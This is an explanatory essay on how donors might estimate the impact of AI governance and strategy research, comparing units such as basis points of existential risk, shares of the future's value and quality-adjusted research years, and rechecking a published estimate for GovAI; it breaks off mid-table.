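# Estimating the impact of AI governance and strategy research, and why some organisations give no figure

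## What donors ask of strategy research, and what an estimate is

Strategy research on artificial intelligence is the study of which problems in the transition to advanced AI matter most and what people should do about them. Its broadest form is called macrostrategy. Small non-profit groups do much of this work, and donors pay for it. A donor choosing between one of these groups and some other use of the money will want to know what another million dollars would achieve. In global health, professional grantmakers routinely answer this kind of question with a back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC), which uses a few rough inputs to estimate the order of magnitude of the answer. They do so much less often in AI strategy, and some research groups give no figure at all.

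Forethought, a British non-profit, is one of those groups. It studies how the world might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI, and in its first year it published more than 20 papers, including one on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Its theory of change (how it expects its work to achieve its goal) is to research neglected topics and pass the findings to people who can act on them. Forethought's *Donate* page lists some results. The careers charity 80,000 Hours told Forethought that the group's research was a main influence on a new ranking of the world's most pressing problems. The research also led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, to found a venture fund for AI safety.

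The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies the norms, policies and institutions that advanced AI may require. Its alumni have gone on to policy jobs in the US government, the European Union and AI companies, according to Giving What We Can's donor profile, *Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, began with research and later added a fellowship that teaches practical policy skills. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that a grantmaker suggested the fellowship and that a grant from his employer was the deciding factor in starting it.

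That employer was Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which is the largest funder in AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient has also funded GovAI. It recommends Forethought to other donors, but Good Ventures does not consider Forethought a good fit for its own preferences, so Forethought raises money mainly from sympathetic individuals, including employees of AI companies. In an appeal to such donors, *Forethought has room for more funding* (2025), the head of Forethought wrote that it was "pretty unclear" how to make a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the group's work.

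Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out two budgets for 2026, $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts or $5.1 million for about 16. The extra million would pay for about three more people and their associated costs. Estimating what those people would change in the world is harder than calculating how many the money would fund.

### The terms, worked through one invented grant

Suppose a group asks for $1 million to draft an AI safety law. The law is meant to lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Small changes in that risk can be measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A law that cut the risk from 10% to 9.9% would remove ten basis points.

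Suppose the legislature has a 5% chance of passing the law if the group drafts it, and a 3% chance if the group gets no money, because somebody else may draft something similar. The grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, which here is two percentage points. A donor who claims all five points is taking credit for three that other people's work would have provided without the grant.

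Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This grant has a 2% chance of making a difference of ten basis points and a 98% chance of making none, so its expected value is 0.2 basis points. Cost-effectiveness is the good achieved per unit of money, in this case 0.2 basis points per million dollars. That is equivalent to $5 million per basis point, which the donor can compare with the figures for other grants.

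The marginal dollar is the next dollar given, and its effect may differ from the average effect of the dollars already spent. Suppose a second donor gives another million, which pays for better lawyers and raises the chance of passage from 5% to 5.5%. That million buys 0.05 basis points, at $20 million per basis point. The average over both millions is $8 million per basis point, so a second donor who relied on the average would think the gift two and a half times as cost-effective as it is.

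Real estimates are often no longer than this. Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving made one about the Jones Act, a century-old US law that keeps foreign ships out of trade between American ports, in a post that Zvi (2026) quotes in *Giving Tuesday*. Coefficient's health and wellbeing teams want at least $1,000 of benefit from each dollar they spend. Matthews wrote that, on that standard, they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of bringing repeal forward by ten years. This implies that the 1% chance is worth $1.7 billion (1,000 times $1.7 million), and therefore that ten years without the Act are worth $170 billion. The calculation puts a price on a percentage point of probability, but it doesn't show whether any campaign can deliver one for that price, and economic data on shipping won't show that either.

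### Bednets and ideas

A charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets has much firmer inputs. In randomised trials, researchers chose by lot which villages received nets, then compared child deaths in villages with and without them. The villages without nets provide the counterfactual, because they show what would have happened anyway. The charity can combine the trial results with the price of a net and the local rate of malaria to estimate a cost per life saved.

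The Slovenian newspaper Delo put the marginal cost of saving a child from disease or hunger at about $5,000 in *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost* (2026), so a million dollars would save about 200 children. Delo added that the cost could rise to $15,000 or more in the coming years, which would cut the number to 67 or fewer. Charities buy the cheaper things first, such as mosquito nets before malaria vaccines, so each further dollar tends to do less.

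Some of the inputs are still choices rather than trial results. To compare a health grant with one that raises incomes, a funder has to decide what health is worth. Open Philanthropy valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a charity that saves such a year for $100 returns 1,000 times its cost. The return a grant must reach to be funded also changes. In 2024 it was slightly over 2,000 times, double the figure Matthews used. But a critic who disagrees with the valuation can change it and redo the calculation without altering the count of deaths.

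A research group has no such count. It publishes an idea once, to everybody, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper. The idea does good only if an official, a company or another researcher takes it up, acts on it, and turns out to be right. In GovAI's best-documented success, a paper by its founder, Allan Dafoe, led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has received $15 million, according to Giving What We Can. That is solid evidence of uptake, meaning observable use of research by others, but it doesn't show how much safer the foundation's work has made anyone, or what its donors would otherwise have done with the money.

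The researchers themselves feel the lack of feedback. In *a personal take on why you should work at forethought maybe*, a Forethought staff member calls the work plausibly important but admits sometimes feeling that the team is "just writing in Google Docs with unclear prospects of getting anywhere". The writer used to do empirical research and misses its faster feedback.

So most funders of this work do without an overall figure. Giving What We Can relies on outside evaluators and does not assess individual charities. It tells donors that GovAI works on a high-impact cause and takes a reasonably promising approach, and that it has no further information on GovAI's cost-effectiveness. Coefficient applies its benefit multiplier to global health and wellbeing but not to AI safety. 80,000 Hours argues that Coefficient must still think its AI grants are about as good, since otherwise it would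 not make them. That may well be true, but it only describes what a funder believes, with no calculation behind it. According to the same review, AI safety grantmakers mostly go by rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They keep back-of-the-envelope calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to get through Congress.

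### More money than people to judge it

This way of working suited a small field. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to give more than $1 billion in 2026.

Much larger sums may come from the AI companies. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by KSL. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the company's staff take part in a scheme under which Anthropic matches their gifts. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026) cites a TechCrunch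 estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion, with about $53 billion to come from the company. The foundation that controls OpenAI holds a stake worth about $130 billion. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the total is likely to be $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

These numbers are uncertain. Ransohoff's forecast covers giving to every cause, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The value of the pledges also depends on the share price. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, about a third of the $112 billion it was worth by November. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks funders to consider an 80% fall in the AI companies' value within two years, which would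 cut the pledge to about $22 billion. Even so, 1% of Ransohoff's lower figure is $370 million a year, close to Coefficient's total giving to AI safety in 2025.

Many of the new donors are likely to ask for numbers. Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. Olson expects the new donors to look for measurable impact.

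Few people can help donors. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. If those people divided $1 billion evenly, each would handle between $17 million and $33 million. While at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that looked good enough to fund get rejected or wait a long time because nobody had time to examine them. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, tens of millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

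Both men were encouraging readers to become grantmakers, but some readers were unconvinced. One, who sometimes evaluates grants for another funder, named five organisations that could put an extra $10 million to good use and asked why Coefficient did not simply fund them. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave general reasons. Some groups want to depend less on Coefficient, some would use the extra money well but not well enough to meet its standard for funding, and some are waiting for its staff to evaluate them. If he is right, the shortage of grantmakers explains only part of the funding gap.

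A newcomer cannot easily use the experts' conclusions either. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, complains that experienced grantmakers share their thinking only in private conversations, so every new funder has to work out the same things from scratch. A donor with half a million dollars to give and no contacts would find a published figure very convenient.

### Making, using and publishing

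Arguments about whether research groups should provide such figures often treat three acts as one. One of these is making an estimate, which means writing down the inputs and multiplying them. The person who does this can discard the result without showing it to anyone. Hazell recommends that people choosing a career estimate what they could bring about with a year and $10 million to $30 million in grants, then compare it with what they would produce as a single researcher.

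Using an estimate privately means letting it influence a decision. Coefficient's health teams, for example, compare a grant's estimated return with the minimum they require. The staff involved know which inputs came from a trial and which a colleague guessed, so they can discount the result accordingly.

Publishing a figure gives it to readers who know none of that, and the publisher loses control of how it is used. Balsa Research, a small group that campaigns against the Jones Act, has already quoted Matthews's $1.7 million from Coefficient's blog in a fundraising letter, which Zvi reprinted in full. The letter emphasises the sentence with the figure and asks for $650,000. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Coefficient had assessed Balsa and judged it good value, when Matthews had only said what a 1% chance of early repeal would be worth.

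An estimate can be worth calculating even when there are good reasons not to publish it or base a grant on it. If donors would misread a figure, a group can calculate it and keep it private. If the inputs are guesses, the result may be too weak to guide a grant, but writing the guesses down can show which of them matters most. An outsider can therefore conclude little from a missing figure. A research group with no number on its website may never have made an estimate, or may have made one and not believed the result. Giving What We Can warns its readers that where it gives no information on a charity's cost-effectiveness, such information may still exist.

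## Choosing the unit of impact

A donor can measure the impact of a $1 million grant for drafting an AI safety law in several ways. The donor can estimate what fraction of a basis point of existential risk the grant removes, how much it raises the expected value of the future, or how many years of useful research it pays for. The donor can also ask what else would be worth giving up to get the law. The choice of unit matters because some good work scores zero in some units, and a figure in one unit rarely converts precisely into another.

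### Basis points of existential risk

Basis points put very different projects on one scale. An asteroid survey and a paper on AI treaties, for example, might each make a permanent catastrophe less likely. Some people prefer a smaller unit for the work of a single person. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, which is a hundredth of a basis point.

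One reader of that post liked the unit because it avoids an argument about the size of the future. Someone who expects 10^20 future people and someone who expects 10^40 can still compare projects in microdooms. Another reader replied that these two people might still disagree about how long the danger will last. Suppose a project lowers the risk over the next ten years by ten basis points. If humanity is safe for good after that, the total risk also falls by ten basis points. If later dangers leave humanity only a 10% chance of surviving, the total risk falls by just one basis point, because nine in ten of the worlds the project saves do not survive those later dangers.

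People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. In a question posted online, Linch Zhang, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, included anything that permanently cuts the value of the future to less than half of what it could have been (*How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%...*, 2021). The philosopher William MacAskill, who works at Forethought, counts only outcomes that leave the future worth almost nothing. A lasting world dictatorship that left the future worth 30% of its potential would be a catastrophe under Zhang's definition but not MacAskill's. A figure in basis points therefore needs to come with a definition of catastrophe and the period it covers.

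### The price of a basis point

Zhang asked how much money the effective altruism movement should be willing to spend to remove one basis point of existential risk. The answer would help researchers decide what to study. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million from asteroids and one in a thousand from climate change. If a basis point is worth $100 million, removing the whole asteroid risk is worth $1 million and removing the whole climate risk is worth $1 billion. A researcher who can find only solutions that cost more than this should probably work on something else.

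Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point if the estimate was robust, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the grant could not wait. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding the work but thought that seed money and further research could be worthwhile. Zhang considered well over $10 billion too much. Zhang derived these numbers by starting with one unnamed project that people had rejected a few years earlier and now supported, despite little new evidence, and then adjusting for personal optimism about the project and for the money the movement might have later.

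Six answers, most of them from the replies to Zhang, range from 0.05 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. Dividing $1 billion by each answer gives the cost per basis point.

| Whose answer | Basis points per $1 billion | Price of one basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 0.05 | $20 billion | Cautious estimate for pandemic research |
| Anonymous | 1 | $1 billion | Middle of a range from $100 million to $10 billion |
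| Oliver Habryka | 1 | $1 billion | Gut feeling |
| Linch Zhang | 3.3 | $300 million | Middle of Zhang's own price bands |
| Simon Skade | 6.5 | $154 million | Guess at the harm from losing $2 billion |
| William Kiely | 10 | $100 million | Assumed value of existing grants |

Skade imagined that effective altruists lost $2 billion of the roughly $50 billion they then had, and guessed that this would raise the risk of catastrophe over the next 100 years from 10% to 10.13%. That is 13 basis points for $2 billion, or about $154 million per basis point.

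Kiely used a method that he himself called wrong. He assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants that save a life for $4,250. Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. At the assumed rates, that reduction would cost between $34 million and $340 million. The calculation is correct, but its answer follows entirely from the multiple he assumed.

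Rewording the question changed the estimate of another respondent, Zach Stein-Perlman. He first guessed that $50 million of well-directed money could buy a basis point. He then asked himself whether he would take $100 million from groups working on the long-term future in exchange for one basis point. He was sure he would not, and cut his estimate to $25 million.

The highest price in the table is 200 times the lowest, mostly because of Open Philanthropy's figure. The other five differ by a factor of ten. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy told 80,000 Hours that the funder estimated about $200 trillion per world saved, and dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point. The estimate was for research that would speed up the response to new pathogens. Cotra described it as conservative and said that work on AI risk looked more cost-effective. A donor who treated this cautious estimate for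 a fallback project as Open Philanthropy's standard for AI grants would probably accept far worse projects than the funder had in mind.

Some respondents were also answering different questions, as Sempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review that he wrote a few years before he published it. One question is how much the future is worth. Sempere's own reply to Zhang used a simple formula:

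value of the future = N × X ÷ d

Here N is the number of people alive at any time, X is the dollar value of a year of one person's life, and d is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later years count for less. With 10 billion people, $10,000 a year and a 3% discount rate, a basis point is worth $333 billion. If the discount rate is 0.01%, it is worth $100 trillion.

One respondent estimated how much could be spent on reducing existential risk by one basis point before global health work would save more lives for the same money. One basis point of a population of 7 billion is 700,000 lives, which at $5,000 per life gives $3.5 billion. With today's population of 8 billion, Open Philanthropy's $20 billion is divided by 800,000 lives and comes to $25,000 per life. That is five times the cost of saving a life with bednets, if only people alive today count.

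A donor choosing between AI groups needs to know how cheaply the best available projects can lower the risk. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. He would pay $6,000 for a good pair if he had to, but he can get an excellent pair for less than $500. Similarly, lowering the risk by one basis point may be worth $333 billion, but nobody should pay that much while cheaper reductions are available.

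Sempere offers two prices for this purpose. He assumes that funders have $3 billion to $15 billion for existential risk and that the risk is 7% to 30%. If they could remove all of it by spending all their money, they would pay about $5.4 million per basis point on average, so he would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. For the upper limit, he imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. That costs about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive.

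The upper limit is more than 500 times the lower one, so most grants will fall in between. The hypothetical law costs $5 million per basis point and narrowly passes the stricter test. The second million dollars spent on better lawyers works out at $20 million per basis point, which fails that test but is still far below every price in the table.

In 2022 Zhang added a warning that the figures were off the cuff, and worried that too much later work would rely on them. According to Sempere, Thomas Kwa drew up an unpublished list of prices for effective altruist projects by working backwards from Zhang's estimate. When two published prices agree, a donor should check whether one was derived from the other.

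### Surviving and flourishing

Measuring only existential risk leaves out work meant to improve a future in which humanity survives. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a Forethought series, argues that this omission could be very large. In his model, Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

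value of the future ≈ S × F

MacAskill's example sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise S to 100% and the value to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise F to 100% and the value to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

No grant will achieve either of these, but the same reasoning applies to small changes. Suppose one grant lowers existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, which raises S from 80% to 80.1%. A second grant pays for research on how countries should share the resources of space, and raises F from 10% to 10.1%.

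| | Grant to lower risk | Grant for space research |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in existential risk | 10 basis points | 0 |
| Value of the future after the grant | 8.01% | 8.08% |
| Gain in the future's value | 0.01 points | 0.08 points |

A donor who counts only reductions in existential risk would give the space research no credit, although in this example it does eight times as much good. MacAskill's list of promising areas for improving F includes the governance of space, the rights of digital beings and giving AI good values. All of these could matter a great deal even if they did nothing to prevent extinction.

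The eight-to-one advantage is S divided by F, so it depends on two guesses. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026) considers estimates ranging from 65% for S and 50% for F, a ratio of 1.3, to 99% for S and 1% for F, a ratio of 99. Somebody more optimistic about human nature might put S at 80% and F at 90%. The ratio would then fall below one, and an extra point of survival would be worth more than an extra point of flourishing.

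S and F may also be linked, which would make survival work less valuable than their simple product suggests. In MacAskill's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%, so F averages 10%. But if work prevents a catastrophe, the world is 95% likely to be the badly run one, because catastrophes are much more likely there. The expected F is then only 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average would imply.

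In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) accept that a survival unit would be good enough if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best, but they reject that picture. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, argues that this century could lock in particular values, institutions and distributions of power, and that people can influence which ones. One reader of the summary objected that most such lock-ins would leave the future worth less than a tenth of what it could have been, in which case they would already count as existential catastrophes.

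That does allow some of the work to be counted, if catastrophe is defined broadly. But a unit with a threshold counts only the changes that cross it. Under Zhang's definition, raising the future from 49% to 51% of its potential counts as preventing a catastrophe, while raising it from 10% to 40% doesn't count at all, even though that makes the future four times as good.

The share of the future's value avoids this problem but is even harder to estimate. MacAskill defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own beliefs about how good the future could be, so two people may be measuring against different futures. He also thinks that if the case for this work fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Forethought raises money for such work, so it has an interest in the argument. Anyone can put other numbers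 into the model, but it gives no way to estimate how much a $1 million research project would change F.

### Quality-adjusted research years

Funders cannot observe S or F, but they can count researchers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, used quality-adjusted research years to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety. One such year equals the work that a research scientist of average ability does in a year on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

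CAIS counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. It also weights research by topic, counting work on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) ten times as much as work on adversarial robustness. For each participant, CAIS multiplies these weights by the time spent on research, the person's productivity at that age and the chance that they still work in AI. It takes off 20% for each year of delay, because it thinks early research does more to shape a field, and adds up the results over a career. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

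CAIS's simplest example leaves out most of these adjustments. A $100,000 programme persuades 100 people to each spend 60 years on research that is a hundredth as relevant as adversarial robustness, instead of on irrelevant research. Each person adds 0.6 quality-adjusted years, so the programme produces 60, or 600 per million dollars.

CAIS then applied the full calculation to real programmes and to the alternative of paying a talented researcher. Several of the programmes took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

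| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist, one year on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One doctoral student, five years on trojans | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
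| Atlas, a programme for students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event comes out about 170 times as cost-effective as hiring the scientist. It cost about $15 per participant, and CAIS expected it to shift each participant's research very slightly for many years. If the event changed nobody's research, the estimate of 29,000 would fall to zero. CAIS did not conclude that it should spend all its money on social events, partly because they are harder to expand than workshops or prizes.

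Other results depend on the weights. CAIS modelled a hypothetical prize for research on making AI averse to seeking power, a topic it weighted at 100, compared with 10 for trojans. The prize would cost $15,000 less than the one for trojans and produce 490 research years instead of 26. Most of that improvement comes from the higher weight, which reflects CAIS's opinion of the topic.

The discount matters most when comparing students with professionals. At 20% a year, one year of research today is worth six years in eight years' time, roughly when a student halfway through a first degree would finish a doctorate. Others think later research will be more useful because it can draw on better models and ideas. Someone who values research 20% more for each year of delay would give up a year of it today for less than three months of it in eight years' time. A donor with that view could easily prefer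 the student programmes.

A more serious problem for strategy research is that the unit gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, as CAIS acknowledged. It would count the months an author spent on a policy paper, and perhaps the researchers the paper inspired, but not a law it helped to pass. Other narrow units, such as quality-adjusted viewer minutes for videos or forecasts of a paper's uptake, also measure only a step towards the goal.

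### Trading one good for another

The last approach is to ask people how much of one good they would exchange for another. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. He invited readers with experience of AI alignment, and especially of AI grantmaking, to value a list of things that donors might pay for. He received 61 responses and kept 50, rejecting the rest mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension question.

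Alexander's base unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which trains people for the field under a mentor. He did not use dollars because a dollar means different things to people who manage different amounts of money. The median respondent thought that giving $1 million to a smart grantmaker who shared their values was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Alexander warned that the answers varied widely and suggested using the results only as a very rough starting point.

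Another item was a five-point improvement in US AI policy. By the median answers, it was worth $8.1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker, 13 technical AI academics, or 32.5 good video explainers. The first two figures match because each academic was worth five researchers and each researcher was worth $125,000, so 13 academics come to about $8.1 million.

One reader, who admitted to being biased, thought this was far too low for the policy of a government with a $6 trillion budget and the power to make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another mostly agreed but said in its defence that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy that much.

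A third reader objected that "5%" was badly defined, because a 5% improvement in the government's competence on AI risk would be easy if that competence were close to zero. Alexander's questionnaire had defined it by asking respondents to imagine the range of possible US AI policies, ordered from worst to best by their own standards, and to move its centre from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The reader agreed that this was clearer but saw little difference between the two percentiles, and would probably still have chosen the videos.

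The objection is a good one even with the definition. Someone who thinks a policy at the 55th percentile would prevent a disaster is valuing something quite different from someone who thinks it would produce a slightly better report, but the median combines their answers as if they had valued the same thing.

The survey is more useful for finding contradictions. Readers calculated from the median answers that improving US policy by five points would take 93 typical policy people or just over four extraordinary ones. One reader thought a couple of these implied rates sounded very wrong. A donor who agrees would have to change at least one of the answers behind those rates, and may learn something by deciding which.

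The rates do not show what the next dollar will buy either. One reader said MATS could add a participant for a quarter or a fifth of $100,000, the rounded value of a researcher, which makes the programme look like a bargain. Another pointed out that the survey valued a typical graduate, and the last person admitted is probably weaker. Most participants have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning about the field before joining, some of it in programmes that other donors paid for.

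### Matching the unit to the decision

A sensible rule is to choose the narrowest unit that can be used to score every option being compared, because narrower units require fewer guesses. Sempere recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers or policy engagement, but says only "maybe" to estimating existential risk directly.

Quality-adjusted research years are enough to compare a workshop with a prize for AI researchers, but not to compare either with a think tank that tries to change laws. For that, a donor can ask how many researchers the think tank's work is worth, as Alexander did, provided that the question describes a particular law or decision and not "five points". To choose between AI, pandemics and asteroids, a donor needs basis points, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same period for all three. If some of the work would make the future better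 if humanity survives, the donor has to compare shares of the future's value, and state S and F so that others can change them.

Converting a narrow result into a wider unit can introduce a larger error than any in the original estimate. One model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* suggests that an additional career in the field averts 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point. If creating a researcher costs $125,000, as Alexander estimates, and ten years' pay adds $1.1 million, the price is about $2.5 million per basis point, a fortieth of what Zhang was comfortable paying. At least one of these figures must be badly wrong, and the microdoom post calls its own models extremely naive. A donor should therefore keep the original result and show the conversion separately.

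The share of the future's value is the only unit that covers all of Forethought's work, which ranges from preventing seizures of power to improving the long-run future. A donor who only needs to choose between Forethought and a similar group can avoid that unit by asking how many of one group's papers are worth as much as one of the other's.

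## Multiplying along the path from research to outcome

A donor who has settled on basis points as the unit still has to estimate how much a research paper changes the risk of catastrophe. The usual method is to divide a group's theory of change into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The estimate for the invented AI safety law needed only two numbers, but estimates for strategy research usually need more, because more has to happen between publishing a paper and preventing a disaster.

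Nuño Sempere published a calculation of this kind for GovAI in 2022. It is short enough to check by hand, and his totals do not follow from his inputs.

### An earlier attempt without totals

In 2021 Sempere reviewed a dozen organisations that work on the long-term future, to see whether numerical evaluation would help donors. For each one he listed the questions an estimate would have to answer, then gave tentative answers. He sometimes found a rough number for part of the work. For the discussion site LessWrong, which had a staff of about six, he treated 100 votes on posts as equivalent to two weeks of a researcher's time. At that rate, the 40,000 votes cast in 2020 were equivalent to about 17 years of research.

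The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a nuclear war blocks sunlight, already had a model of its own impact. It gave a 95% probability that extra money for ALLFED's cause would do more good than extra money for AI safety. Sempere put his own numbers into a similar model and got about 50%. ALLFED replied with a shorter illustration. It assumed a 10% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next 30 years, that such a war would cost humanity 10% of its long-term potential, and that food research would prevent half of that loss. Multiplying the three gives half a percentage point of humanity's potential, roughly equivalent to reducing existential risk by 50 basis points. This is 250 times the expected effect of the invented law, although none of the three inputs looks extravagant.

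Sempere did not produce overall figures that would let a donor rank the twelve organisations. In *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* (2022), he called his evaluations "very shallow" and noted that most used custom units or none. By his own count, he had also made two significant mistakes in an earlier review of 24 grants, and significant errors on at least three of the posts in a review of ten prize-winning posts.

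Sempere thought GovAI was doing particularly valuable work and praised how clearly it had explained its path to impact. He later based the structure of his estimate on that explanation.

### GovAI's account of its own impact

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, describes research as taking effect in two stages. Researchers build up what he calls assets, and decision-makers later draw on them. The decision-makers might be AI researchers, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared sense of the risks and a supply of competent advisers whom powerful people trust.

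Many funders and researchers think of a grant as buying written answers to specific questions, which Dafoe calls the product model. It suits vaccine research, where everyone can see in advance what a usable result would be. In AI governance, he estimates that perhaps 80% of the value comes instead from what happens while researchers write papers. They gain expertise and authority, the field attracts people from other disciplines, and junior staff get training and then jobs, which Dafoe calls the field-building model. He still thinks the best way to build the field may be to aim for good papers, much as governments award science grants on the merits of the research while hoping for skilled workers and new companies.

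Dafoe's main illustration is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have planned for decades ahead, such as espionage, the politics of Eastern Europe and the temperaments of a few officials. Experts could help only if they could adapt what they knew and had the negotiators' trust. Dafoe expects any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance to fail, though the people who tried to write it would be better prepared.

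He allows that the written product matters more when a problem becomes urgent and somebody has to draft a text, such as the constitution of a new international body.

This theory is persuasive but hard to quantify. If Dafoe is right, most of GovAI's value depends on jobs its researchers have not yet taken and decisions nobody has yet faced.

### Four numbers and a product

Sempere's estimate appears near the end of *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, which is mainly about six researchers' comparisons of grants. He offered it as a quick example of an alternative: estimating each step on the way to the outcome. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Sempere assumed:

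- a 12% chance that somebody builds AGI before 2030;
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens by then;
- a 90% chance that DeepMind is the builder, if it happens in Britain;
- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that things then go well, thanks to GovAI.

The first three numbers give a 3.24% chance that DeepMind builds AGI in Britain before 2030. GovAI adds five percentage points to the chance of success in that case, so the whole calculation is:

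0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

That is 0.162%, or 16.2 basis points. Sempere's post gives 8.1, exactly half as much, probably because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. That would be correct if GovAI raised the chance of success by 5% of its starting value, from 50% to 52.5%. For a rise from 50% to 55%, subtracting the starting value already gives the full increase of 5 percentage points, so it should not be multiplied by 50%.

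### Replacing single numbers with ranges

Sempere then redid the estimate with ranges, to avoid a problem with multiplying single best guesses that *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) describes. The paradox is that there are so many stars and yet no sign of other civilisations. In the paper's toy example, civilisations arise only if nine conditions are met, and the best guess for the probability of each is 0.1. Multiplying the guesses gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so a galaxy with many billions of stars looks almost certain not to be empty. But if the true values are uncertain, several could be far below 0.1 at once, and an empty galaxy becomes quite plausible.

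Sempere wrote his ranges in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates that his own organisation was developing. According to the *Squiggle Functions Reference*, writing "a to b" produces a lognormal distribution with a 90% chance of falling between the two numbers. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity is as likely to be half its median as double it. The endpoints of the range determine everything else:

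median = √(a × b)

σ = ln(b ÷ a) ÷ 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations spanned by the middle 90% of a bell curve. Sempere's range for GovAI's improvement was 0.1 to 10 percentage points, which gives a median of 1 point, a σ of 1.40 and a mean of about 2.7 points. The mean is higher than the median because values can be nine or more points above the median but at most one point below it. Sempere's code discards any probability above 100%, which lowers the mean to 2.6 points.

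Recalculating all four inputs in this way gives the following results.

| Input | Single number | 90% range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| In Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 22% | 25% |
| By DeepMind | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% | 89% |
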